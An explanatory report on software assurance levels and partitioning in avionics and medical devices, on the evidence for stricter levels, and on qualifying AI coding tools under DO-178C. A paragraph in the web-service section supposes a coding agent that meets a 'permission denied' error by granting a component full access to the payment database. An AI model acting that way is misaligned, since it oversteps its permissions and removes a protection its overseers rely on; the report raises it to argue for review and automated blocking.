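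A timer meant to catch a stuck program must be out of that program's reach. On the Magellan spacecraft, a program got into a loop that did nothing except reset its timer. Even a working timer is not enough if the stuck program has locked a device that others need, so Rushby recommends that a separate partition manage each shared device. He also advises against letting one partition wait for another's reply when partitions run on a fixed schedule. The requesting partition should leave its request, carry on, and collect the answer in a later slot.

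A program can do harm by sending commands to equipment it should not control. The Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault sent garbage over a shared data line, and an attached device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters. A trusted component between the programs and the equipment can reject such commands. Some devices write directly to memory, bypassing the hardware unit that checks access, so designers also have to restrict which addresses those devices can reach.

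Partitions have to exchange some information. The kernel allows only the channels that the system's designers have specified, and gives each pair of partitions its own buffer so that one sender cannot overwrite another's message. The receiving program must still allow for any value the sender might put in the buffer. Partitioning cannot stop an autopilot from acting on a believable but wrong altitude. If a wrong altitude could cause a catastrophe, the program that calculates it needs a strict assurance level, however well isolated it is.

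### Who checks the partitioning?

A partitioning mechanism is at least as critical as the most critical function it protects. A kernel that separates level A software from level D software must therefore meet level A. This may be why the check on partitioning is the only design check that DO-178C still requires at level D.

Keeping the separation mechanism small helps. Rushby describes two designs. In one, the partitions run on top of a full operating system, so their separation depends on a great deal of code. In the other, a minimal kernel separates the partitions, and each has its own copy of the remaining operating system services. A fault in those services then stays inside one partition, and developers have much less code to assure at the highest level.

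Rapita Systems quotes a warning that an operating system's compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. The specification describes what the separation should do, and the developer still has to show that a particular product does it on a particular computer.

Multicore processors, which run several programs at once on separate cores, make this harder to show. Aviation Today's *Interference Poses Biggest Challenge to Using Multicore Processors in Avionics* describes how the cores compete for shared resources and delay one another. Suppose the autopilot normally finishes its work in 35 milliseconds of a 40-millisecond slot. If a program on another core uses the shared memory heavily at the same time, the work might take 50. The autopilot then misses its deadline, although no program has exceeded its slot or touched another's data.

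Rapita Systems notes that DO-178C and ARINC 653 were both written with single-core processors in mind. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), advisory circular AC 20-193, adds objectives for multicore processors. Like the circular on DO-178C, AC 20-193 is not binding. A team that moved proven single-core software to a multicore processor could not rely on its old evidence alone to show that the partitions were separate.

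### Sharing a dangerous function between independent components

Designers can also lower a component's level through redundancy, so that no single component's error causes the accident. Suppose an engine's thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft on the runway, would cause a catastrophe if it opened in flight. If one component commands the reverser and an independent lock holds it shut until the wheels are on the ground, both would have to go wrong for that to happen.

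The rule comes from ARP4754A, the 2010 version of the SAE document on developing aircraft and systems. *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels* (Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues) summarises it, and *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), a Boeing engineer's slides on the draft, gives more detail. The table shows the minimum levels when all the components would have to fail together.

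| Failure condition | No independence | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One component at A, the others at C | Two components at B, any others at C |
| Hazardous | B | One component at B, the others at D | Two components at C, any others at D |
| Major | C | One component at C, the others by their own effects | Two components at D, any others by their own effects |

The reverser's command software could therefore be level A and its lock level C, or both could be level B, but two level C components would not be enough. A component also may not go below the level that its own failure requires. If a jammed lock would be a hazardous failure condition by itself, the lock needs level B even when the command software is level A.

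Applying the rule repeatedly would create a loophole. If two Bs can replace an A, and two Cs can replace a B, then four Cs could apparently replace an A. Beland jokingly calls this reasoning "DALgebra". The draft rules it out by requiring designers to stay in the row of the original failure condition, however many times they divide the function.

The work of combining the components also stays at level A for a catastrophic failure condition, even if both components are level B. Designers must show that the components are independent, with different requirements so that one misunderstanding does not affect both, and different designs so that one coding error does not. If the command software and the lock use the same program to detect that the wheels are on the ground, that program needs level A.

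Beland says the rule does not endorse having separate teams write versions of the same program. This caution fits the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A lock with a different, simpler job than the command software is a better candidate for credit than a second version of that software written by another team.

Which option is cheaper depends on the cost of each level. Sorokos and colleagues use illustrative costs of 50 for level A, 40 for B and 20 for C, which makes A with C cheaper (70) than B with B (80). If level B cost 30, B with B would be cheaper (60). A large aircraft system may have hundreds of thousands of possible allocations, so they use software to search for a cheap one.

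ARP4754B has since replaced the 2010 version. *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a summary by the training company AFuzion, lists changes to how levels are assigned, so engineers on a current project should check the newer text before relying on these combinations.

### Segregation in IEC 62304

Under clause 4.3 of IEC 62304, when a manufacturer divides a software system into items, each item inherits the system's class. An item can have a lower class only if the manufacturer documents a rationale explaining how that item is segregated from the more dangerous ones. The same rules apply when the manufacturer divides an item further.

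Annex B of the standard illustrates this with a small tree. The whole system is class C, and the manufacturer divides it into items X and Y, then divides Y into W and Z:

- Z contains everything that could contribute to death or serious injury, so it is class C.
- W could contribute only to a non-serious injury, so it is class B.
- Y contains Z, so it is class C.
- X is class A.

The tree needs two rationales, one for separating X from Y and one for separating W from Z. If the separation between X and Y fails, X becomes class C. If only the separation between W and Z fails, W becomes class C and X can stay in class A. The whole system is class C in every case.

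The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to base these rationales on the architecture and on weak coupling, meaning that the items depend on each other as little as possible. For example, an item that never calls another is more weakly coupled than one that does. Running the items on different hardware is a particularly strong argument. IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer choose the method, but avionics developers must also show that no partition can slow another down.

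Under the 2015 amendment, manufacturers classify each item by asking the same questions about hazardous situations and remaining risk that they now ask about the whole system. When a task covers a group of items, such as a test of several together, the highest class in the group applies unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a lower one.

The substitution is ambiguous. Read literally, it would let a manufacturer lower an item's class because another item in the same system acts as a safeguard, but the Johner Institute gives no credit for such safeguards. The institute's reading is safer, because two items in one system usually share a processor, a power supply and an operating system, and a failure in any of these could disable both items at once.

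### Worked example: an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose its software has four parts. Dose control runs the motor, and a flow monitor stops the pump if the measured flow exceeds the set rate. A screen lets nurses enter and check the dose, and a usage log counts operating hours so the hospital knows when to service the pump.

| Part | No segregation | Segregated on one processor | Monitor on its own hardware |
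|---|---|---|---|
| Dose control | C | C | C, or A if the monitor makes the remaining risk acceptable |
| Flow monitor | C | C | C |
| Screen | C | C | C |
| Usage log | C | A | A |

Without segregation, all four parts are class C, because dose control could deliver a fatal overdose and the others inherit its class. The manufacturer then has to write a detailed design for the usage log and verify each of its units, even though the log can't hurt anyone by itself.

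To put the log in class A, the manufacturer has to block every way the log could disturb dose control. The log needs its own memory and a limit on its processor time, and it must not control the motor. Dose control should send the log a copy of the operating hours and carry on without waiting for a reply, so a full or broken log does not delay the next dose. If nurses later start using the log to work out how much of the drug a patient has had, the log is no longer harmless, and the manufacturer has to classify it again.

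The screen stays in class C even with perfect segregation, because segregation only protects the rest of the software from faults in the screen. A screen that shows 1 millilitre an hour instead of 10 could lead a nurse to increase a dose that is already correct. The flow monitor would not catch this, because the pump would deliver exactly what the nurse had entered.

The flow monitor is class C because software that implements a safeguard takes its class from the risk that the safeguard controls. Otherwise, the manufacturer could argue that dose control is harmless because of the monitor, and that the monitor is harmless because dose control normally works.

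Moving the monitor to its own hardware lets the manufacturer argue for a lower class for dose control, but only if stopping the pump is safe. A short interruption may be tolerable for a painkiller, but an interruption could kill a patient who needs the drug to keep up their blood pressure. So a pump that hospitals use for many drugs would probably need class C dose control even with a separate monitor. The largest dependable saving from segregation therefore comes from classing the usage log lower.

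### What would count as separation in a web service

An online shop's payment component could charge customers wrongly, while its recommendation component could suggest the wrong shoes. A team that wants to check the recommendation component less strictly needs, in principle, the same evidence that a fault in that component cannot spread to payments. Rushby's routes suggest how much protection each common measure gives.

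| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate folders in one program | Nothing while the program runs | Every route |
| Separate processes | Writing into each other's memory, and most crashes | Competition for processor time, memory and disk |
| Limits on each process | One component using up the machine | Wrong data and unwanted commands |
| Separate accounts with narrow permissions | Changing the other's data or issuing refunds | Errors in data that payments reads |
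| Separate databases | Damage to shared tables, and long queries that lock them | Overload, if both databases run on one server |

Most of these measures take little effort, and a team that combines the last four has a reasonable case for classing some components lower. The separation would still be weaker than avionics partitioning because it relies on a large general-purpose operating system. But the worst outcome in a shop is usually less severe than a plane crash, so weaker evidence may be enough.

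Separation probably fails most often because components share data. If both components write to the same customer table, a faulty recommendation update could delete the addresses that payments relies on, even if the two run on separate machines. Separation also fails if the checkout page waits for the recommendation component to reply, because a slow reply then stops customers from paying. The team can set a short time limit, after which the page loads without recommendations, much as Rushby's partitions carry on without waiting for one another.

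Shared code is harder to notice. Two components in separate processes may use the same currency library, and an error in it would affect both. The library needs the stricter checking, as would the wheel sensor program shared by the thrust reverser and its lock.

By the same reasoning, the files that set permissions, limits and network rules should be reviewed as strictly as the most critical component they protect. A coding agent that hits a "permission denied" error while fixing the recommendations component might solve it by giving that component full access to the payment database. The edit could be a single line in a file that nobody regards as part of payments, and it would remove the reason for reviewing the recommendations component lightly. The team can use an automated check to block such edits until a person approves them.

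Separation can also make updates easier. *Partitioning* (Charrier, 2015) gives two reasons for separating components, to combine software of different levels and to limit the impact of system updates. Limiting that impact may matter more for a web service than for an aircraft, since agents may change the service's code many times a day.

Rushby's practical benchmark also suggests a test. The team can run payments on a copy of the service while making the recommendation component crash, use all available memory, hold its database connections open and return nonsense. If payments slow down or fail, the separation is incomplete. Otherwise, the team has evidence of separation only for the faults it tried.

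Avionics partitioning also provides less protection than a web service needs, because Rushby's definition requires it to stop one partition from changing another's data but not from reading it. He accepts that a program may find values left behind by the previous one, as long as it does not rely on them, though he says this would be unacceptable in computer security. In an online shop, a recommendation component that can read card numbers could cause serious harm without changing anything, so the team would have to block reading as well as writing before checking that component less strictly.

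## Whether stricter levels produce safer software

Separating the light counter from the autopilot saves money because the counter then needs less checking, but this makes sense only if the extra checking of the autopilot achieves something. There is good evidence that software built to strict levels tends to end up in safe systems, but very little that the strict levels cause the safety. If they do, the same autopilot built to level C would have more dangerous faults.

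### The service record of certified avionics

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reports that no crash in passenger service had by then been attributed to a software error, though there had been lesser accidents and incidents. His claim covers airlines and airspace run to North American and Western European standards. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, make the same claim for software certified under DO-178, relying on an earlier source. Software has also prevented crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur when pilots lost track of their position and flew sound aircraft into the ground. Rushby reports that warning systems, which would be impossible without software, have largely ended such accidents.

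This record has no comparison group. No airline has flown a similar fleet with flight controls built to level D, so nobody knows how many more crashes there would have been. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway that grew out of a 2014 workshop, points out that careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software, without the standard causing the safety. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

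Rushby suggests other explanations too. The industry investigates every accident and learns from it, new aircraft closely resemble old ones, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. He concludes that DO-178B, the version then in use, seems effective, perhaps partly because of these conditions. A single set of rules may suit medical devices less well, because they differ so much from one another.

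The record also covers whole aircraft, which carry software of every level, so even if it proved that certification works, it would not show that level A software is safer than level B.

The record also leaves out some deaths. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people but do not count as software errors, because MCAS pushed the nose down as designed. The record therefore mainly supports the narrower conclusion that avionics developers are good at building what the requirements describe. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in implementing them.

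### Why a level has no failure rate

Failure conditions have probability targets, but the assurance levels require checks that the software is correct, and higher levels require more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is unclear how more evidence of correctness could assure a lower failure rate. The obvious way to measure that rate is to run the software and count the failures.

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, a team must test long enough that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of running without a failure. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, or 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand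 computers running continuously.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once. They think cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

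They also looked for shortcuts. Testing faster than real time helps with a program that receives an input once a month, but a flight control system receives about ten a second. Another idea is to remove bugs one at a time, plot how the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, finding just the last bug that kept the program above the target failure rate would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

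*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) finds a similar limit on how much confidence failure-free testing justifies. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and there is no other reason to trust it, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours needs a billion failure-free hours of testing first, or strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

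A strict development process might give grounds for believing that new software meets its reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini assume that each project using a given process has the same unknown chance of success, and that nobody has prior evidence about that chance. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give 11/12, leaving an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a company cannot know that its ten earlier products met a target of one failure in a billion hours without testing them for billions of hours.

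Years of airline service do not solve the problem either. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 60 million hours in its lifetime. If the software never caused a catastrophe in that time, the owners could be 95% confident only that the rate of catastrophic failures was below one in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the target. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Hardly any test would find such a fault, but this fleet would encounter it once or twice.

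The limit applies only to extremely low failure rates. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 computers can complete in 30 hours. The tests must resemble real use, and the software must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, and ruling this out by testing requires another long run. This is a serious restriction for a service whose code changes many times a day.

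Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so simulation now allows far more testing. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, argues that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are right. IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

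### German's comparison of level A and level B

The most direct comparison of levels comes from Andy German of the British defence research company QinetiQ. His *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) describes what analysts found in military aircraft software that others had written. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for anomalies such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled engines, flight surfaces, fuel, warnings and other functions.

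According to German, the rate of anomalies did not differ significantly between level A and level B code built under DO-178B. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run, at both levels. The anomaly rate did vary visibly with the programming language.

| Language | Average lines of code per anomaly | Anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 to 38 | 26 to 167 |
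| Pascal | 20 | 50 |
| Ada | 40 | 25 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for rigorous analysis | 250 | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. German estimates that an average military aircraft has around 500,000 lines of safety-critical software. If all of it were typical Ada, it would contain about 12,500 anomalies, of which perhaps 125 would matter for safety. In SPARK, it would contain about 2,000, with perhaps 20 affecting safety. These figures are rough because the 1% may not hold for every language.

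German's result is weak evidence against a large benefit from level A. The article gives no counts by level, nor the number of programs examined at each level. If the analysts examined only a few, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Levels A and B differ mainly in MC/DC and in how many checks need independence, so comparing them doesn't test the much larger step between levels C and D. MC/DC may also have led testers to remove faults that static analysis doesn't look for. German concludes that developers should use static analysis as well as testing, because even very thorough testing leaves these anomalies behind.

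The language figures have the same weakness as the service record. A company that chooses SPARK probably cares more than most about correctness, so its code might have had fewer anomalies in any language.

The dead code is harder to explain, because both levels require developers to investigate code that the tests never reach, so little of it should have survived. DO-178B allows code that developers have deliberately switched off, and the analysts may have counted some of this as dead. Otherwise, some teams did not carry out the analysis as intended, or accepted poor explanations. Graydon and Holloway distinguish between assessing a standard as written and as applied, and German's programs are evidence only of how well developers applied DO-178B.

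### How many mistakes MC/DC catches

The most disputed difference between levels A and B is MC/DC, the level A rule that tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. There is little controlled evidence on how effective it is. Graydon and Holloway report differing opinions and little public data, and Jack Ganssle, a columnist on embedded software, also says there is little evidence.

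The landing gear horn gives a feel for what MC/DC can and cannot do. Its correct rule is "(a AND b) OR c", with a for gear up, b for below 500 feet and c for the test button. A programmer could make ten simple mistakes in writing it:

- leave out one of the three conditions;
- reverse one of the three, for example by checking that the gear is down;
- reverse the whole result;
- write OR for AND, or AND for OR;
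- put the brackets in the wrong place, as in "a AND (b OR c)".

The table shows how many of the ten each set of tests would catch, if the testers choose the tests from the correct rule.

| Measure | Tests | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | TTF | 4 |
| Decision coverage | TTF, TFF | 7 |
| MC/DC | TTF, TFF, FTF, TFT | 9 |
| MC/DC, with a different fourth test | TTF, TFF, FTF, FTT | 10 |

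Tests that meet each stricter measure catch more faults. The set of four tests that catches nine faults misses the misplaced brackets, which would stop the test button from working when the gear is down. The faulty program still reaches full MC/DC on these tests. Two teams could therefore report the same coverage for this program when only one had found the fault.

The example makes MC/DC look better than it is in one way. Tools measure coverage on the code as written, so the horn program without a height condition could reach full MC/DC. MC/DC's advantage over other tests also depends on programmers making simple mistakes like these. A decision with three conditions can respond to its eight possible inputs in 256 ways, 255 of them wrong. Any four different tests rule out 240 of the wrong ones, or 94%, whether or not they achieve MC/DC.

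MC/DC also can't add much where decisions are simple, as about four in five were in the 1995 count of level A software.

However, counting the faults that test sets find may undervalue MC/DC. Rushby points out that testers must derive the tests from the requirements but reach high coverage of the code. This works only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, with the same branches. A team that knows it must achieve MC/DC therefore has a reason to write better requirements, and may prevent the forgotten height condition before anyone runs a test. An experiment that gave people finished code to test would miss this benefit.

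### What a proper test would need

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends good practices such as configuration management and automated re-testing but says they are "in themselves no silver bullet". It proposes that developers instead start from explicit claims about what a system will and won't do, and support them with evidence and expertise. Graydon and Holloway cite the report for the view that definitive evidence is rarely available for any technique that the standards require. This view is an expert judgement based on existing knowledge, so it does not show that the techniques fail.

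Testing whether standards work requires a definition of "work," and Graydon and Holloway describe several possibilities. A standard might limit uncertainty about how software will behave, make particular mistakes less common, keep out incompetent developers, or give regulators leverage to insist on safer designs. It could do well on one and badly on another. For example, a standard whose objectives catch few faults could still save lives by discouraging companies that can't manage the paperwork from building autopilots.

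John McDermid, one of the workshop's participants, proposed comparing bug reports, incidents and accidents to see whether software built to stricter levels has fewer dangerous faults. Companies are reluctant to release such records, and they count bugs differently. One might log every fault, while another logs only those found after the first round of testing. Graydon and Holloway suggest having a trusted intermediary collect the data and remove the companies' names.

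Even with perfect records, it would be hard to compare faults across levels, because level A and level D software do different jobs. A flight control program is probably harder to write than a program that counts cabin light switches, so it might have more faults despite better checking. A fair comparison would need similar programs built to different levels, and the regulations are designed to prevent that for dangerous functions.

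Experiments can avoid this by assigning the level at random, for example by asking some teams to build a small program to level A and others to level C. Graydon and Holloway warn that the volunteers are often students and the programs small. A more fundamental problem, according to Butler and Finelli, is that experimenters can compare methods only by counting failures. They can therefore show which method is better for software that fails fairly often, but not for software that almost never fails, as level A software should.

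### Levels as grounds for confidence

Defenders of the levels can accept that no level corresponds to a failure rate. Graydon and Holloway quote DO-178C's stated aim, which is to help determine with "an acceptable level of confidence" that airborne software complies with the airworthiness requirements. On this reading, the levels would specify how much confidence society wants before it relies on a program.

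Rushby describes certification as an argument in which evidence supports claims about safety. For avionics, regulations supply the claims and DO-178B lists the evidence, but nobody wrote down the argument that connects them. He thinks the committee that wrote DO-178B must have worked through it in its debates. Holloway and Graydon's study later tried to recover this argument.

Each objective addresses a particular doubt about the software. Structural coverage is meant to catch tests that passed only because they skipped some of the code, and independence guards against the tester misunderstanding the requirement in the same way as the programmer. Developers leave many such doubts open at level D because the worst outcome is minor, but they have to address nearly all of them at level A.

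This reading also offers a way out of Rushby's conundrum. A program without dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it flies, so the chance that a program ever fails dangerously cannot exceed the chance that it contains a dangerous fault. If the evidence makes a regulator 99% sure that there is none, the risk is at most 1% over the life of the fleet. The FAA's target for a catastrophic failure condition allows a risk of about 6% over 60 million hours. A regulator who was 94% sure that the software had no fault that could cause that condition would therefore have the same protection, without a billion-hour test.

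Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practices are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular failure rate, and that standards that tie the practices to failure rates confuse the two.

Nobody has measured whether satisfying the level A objectives justifies 50%, 94% or 99.9% confidence. If even a few of German's anomalies with safety implications were in level A code, that code was not perfect, although an anomaly may never cause a failure.

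A more modest defence of levels is that they help companies divide limited effort. Suppose a company has 100 hours to review an autopilot and a cabin light counter, and an hour of review finds as many faults in one as in the other. It should spend most of the hours on the autopilot, because each fault there could do far more harm. This holds whether reviewers find one fault an hour or one a week, so the company needs to believe that reviewing helps but doesn't need to know how much.

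But the rationing argument supports spending more on dangerous software in general, not on MC/DC in particular. German reports that analysts found about 60% of all the anomalies by reading through the code. An independent analysis of an aircraft's safety-critical code cost less than $13 million on average, under 0.4% of the aircraft's development cost. A company might get more safety from such an analysis than from extra coverage, but without better data it would largely be guessing.

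### The criticism that the levels are a convention

Littlewood and Strigini have sharply criticized the link between levels and safety. In 2011, they wrote that there was little hard evidence that practices graded by criticality improve the chances of success. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability to infer from following the practices for a given level. They had earlier described the position of DO-178B, roughly, as one in which regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot show that anyone has achieved it, and so accept another method that is not sufficient. Some readers called this description a caricature.

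Others have used the same argument to defend DO-178B, saying the standard is right not to require proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate because nobody can provide it. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They think that if engineers cannot show that a system meets its target, society should decide openly whether to accept a less demanding target, at least for the first years of service, or to do without the system.

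The exact lines between levels are probably a convention, since even the committee that wrote DO-178C agreed little on the reasons for them, but the levels may still be useful. Rushby says standards contain a community's accumulated experience and set a minimum that makes systems very likely to be adequately safe. Their weakness is that nobody may notice when a standard suits a particular system badly, because developers only have to show that they followed it. A company can instead write its own argument that its system is safe, called a safety case, but this can fail badly too. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

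Littlewood and Strigini most want the industry to track its results. Engineers increasingly use mathematical proof to show that a program has some property, such as never dividing by zero. But as of 2011, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

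## Code written by tools and by AI agents

The software level depends only on the effect of a failure, so a landing gear horn that needs level C needs it whether the code comes from an employee, a contractor or a coding agent. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, makes companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

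The FAA also tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, not as a person, because describing AI as a colleague blurs who is responsible. On this view, a coding agent is a tool. DO-178C has rules for tools that do part of the developers' work, and these rules determine when a team needs evidence about the tool as well as the code.

### When a tool needs evidence of its own

DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires and if nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes.

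A faulty compiler, for example, could introduce an error into the horn when it translates the source code for the processor. Teams seldom qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer anyway. But if a team accepts a structural coverage tool's report without checking it, the team has to qualify the tool, because measuring coverage is a required step.

DO-178C sorts the tools that need qualification by three criteria:

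- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as code generators, which could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that automate one check and also give the team a reason to cut back another step. For example, an analyser might prove that no calculation in the horn's code can overflow, and the team might then skip some robustness tests as well as the review for overflow.
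- Criterion 3 covers tools that could only miss an error in the check they automate, such as the coverage tool.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table is based on the one in the FAA's circular on DO-178C.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
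| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, sets the objectives for each TQL. TQL-1 takes work comparable to developing level A software. At TQL-5, the team mainly has to show that the tool works in the setting where they use it, and needs no evidence of how the vendor built it. The requirements are stricter for tools that write code than for tools that check it, probably because a generator can create a fault, while a checker can only miss one that is already there.

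DO-178B divided tools into only two types, development and verification. If a tool qualified as a verification tool under DO-178B now falls under criterion 2 at level A or B, the FAA wants the team to requalify it at TQL-4. An AI reviewer would fall under criterion 2 if a team used it to replace a human reviewer and then cut its testing because the reviews looked good.

### A qualified code generator

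Suppose a team draws the horn's logic as a diagram, with one block for AND and another for OR, and a generator turns each block into a fixed piece of C code. If the generator is not qualified, engineers must check its code as if a person had written it. At level A, six of the nine objectives for checking the code and its integration concern the source code itself. A team whose generator is qualified at TQL-1 can rely on it for much of this work.

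The team must still check the diagram against the high-level requirements and test the finished program, because the generator would copy any mistake in the diagram into the code.

A generator like this can be qualified because its vendor can list everything it has to do. It has a limited set of blocks, each with defined settings, and the vendor can state what code each should produce. Testers then check the generator against these requirements. Qualification is expensive, but the vendor can spread the cost over many customers as long as the generator stays the same. If the generator or its operating environment changes, the team has to analyse the effect before relying on it again.

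### A language model whose output people check

Suppose an engineer gives the horn's low-level requirements to a language model, which returns 40 lines of C. The engineer compares every line with the requirements, and a colleague writes tests from the requirements and runs them on the aircraft's computer. They record the links from requirements to code and tests. The team has not used the model to skip any step required at level C, so the model needs no qualification. The team could switch models without changing its argument for compliance.

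Levels A and B also require an independent check. If the model is a tool, the developer is presumably the engineer who gave it instructions and accepted the result. That engineer's own review would not count as independent, even if they typed none of the code and read it carefully.

The exemption ends when the team stops checking the model's output. If a model writes level C code and nobody reviews it, the model falls under criterion 1 and must be qualified to TQL-3. If a model reviews the code and nobody checks its reviews, it must be qualified to at least TQL-5.

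Level D does not require code review, so a team that meets the level's requirements for testing and records could apparently use code that no person has read, without qualifying the model.

### Why a general language model is hard to qualify

Qualifying a tool starts with a statement of what it must do, and nobody can write a useful statement for a general-purpose model. "Produces correct code for any requirement" is clear, but no set of tests could cover it. A narrower statement, such as "turns tables of this format into C code", would be testable, but a conventional generator could probably do that job more predictably.

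At the stricter levels, the team also needs evidence of how the tool was developed, from requirements through design to code. A model's behavior comes from numerical weights that training adjusts automatically, and the FAA acknowledges that nobody can trace such weights to higher-level requirements. The FAA was discussing AI on board aircraft, but the same difficulty applies to a model that writes code on the ground.

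Suppliers also replace their models often, and a hosted model may change without the customer doing anything. Evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. A team can avoid this by downloading a model with published weights and keeping it unchanged for the life of the project.

The most familiar objection is that the output varies. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk from Wind River, which sells operating systems for aircraft, Charrier (2026) argues that probabilistic results do not really fit a qualification process built on predictability. He also asks how the developer trained the model, and whether anyone can estimate how many errors it misses or explain its decisions. He says a person has to stay involved until the standards change.

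Teams can reduce the variation by keeping the software, hardware and settings fixed, so that the same request gives the same code. That code may still be wrong, and a slightly reworded requirement may produce quite different code. A qualified generator is more useful because engineers can predict what it will do with a new diagram.

A team could instead try to qualify a frozen model statistically. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives a calculation like the one for failure-free test hours: n independent trials without an error justify 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. If a model wrote 3,000 functions without a mistake, its error rate on similar functions would probably be below one in 1,000. A program of 5,000 functions could then still contain about five faulty ones. This might be good enough for a web shop, but a team needs much stronger evidence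 before it stops checking level A code.

### What aviation regulators have said

EASA has come closest to stating when an AI tool needs qualification. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that assurance effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI. Under this approach, a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An organisation that relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

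This closely resembles DO-178C's existing rule, with one possible difference. DO-178C lets the author of level C code review it, but EASA's exemption refers to independent verification. Read literally, the paper would require a second person at level C if an unqualified AI tool wrote the code. EASA may not have intended this, since the paper covers AI tools of all kinds and does not discuss coding agents. The paper is also a contribution to an international discussion, so nobody has to comply with it.

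Binding European rules on AI in aviation are still some way off, and the first ones will not settle how to assure AI-written code. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them by September. The proposal covers AI systems that assist people or cooperate with them, for example by helping a crew compare options. A second proposal will adapt it to particular areas of aviation. The slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller, November 2025) show AI-based tools as a separate strand of the agency's work.

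In its roadmap, the FAA says that language models might eventually automate software development, testing and traceability with more assurance than people achieve by hand, since people make mistakes in these tasks too. It also warns that models can invent material or ignore some of the criteria, so it treats the subject as a high priority for research. The agency is considering whether to extend DO-330.

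The FAA planned to draft a policy by the end of 2024 telling applicants to disclose their use of AI, both in aircraft systems and in preparing documents, and to discuss it with the agency early. It is unclear whether the agency finished the policy, dropped it or has not yet released it. Its web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, last updated on 28 September 2026, listed no drafts, which is consistent with all three.

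According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a US defence department instruction of September 2026 classes AI-generated code as unverified input. Such code, including scripts and automated tests, must pass the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. The instruction does not apply to civil aircraft, but it resembles aviation's assurance levels in that the type of function determines whether a person must approve the change.

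New standards may eventually make it easier to qualify AI tools. The draft international standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying such tools, according to *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides also list ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard due at the end of 2026. That standard covers how to develop machine-learning components, so it may help little with a general model that a supplier has already trained.

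### Is model-written code "software of unknown provenance"?

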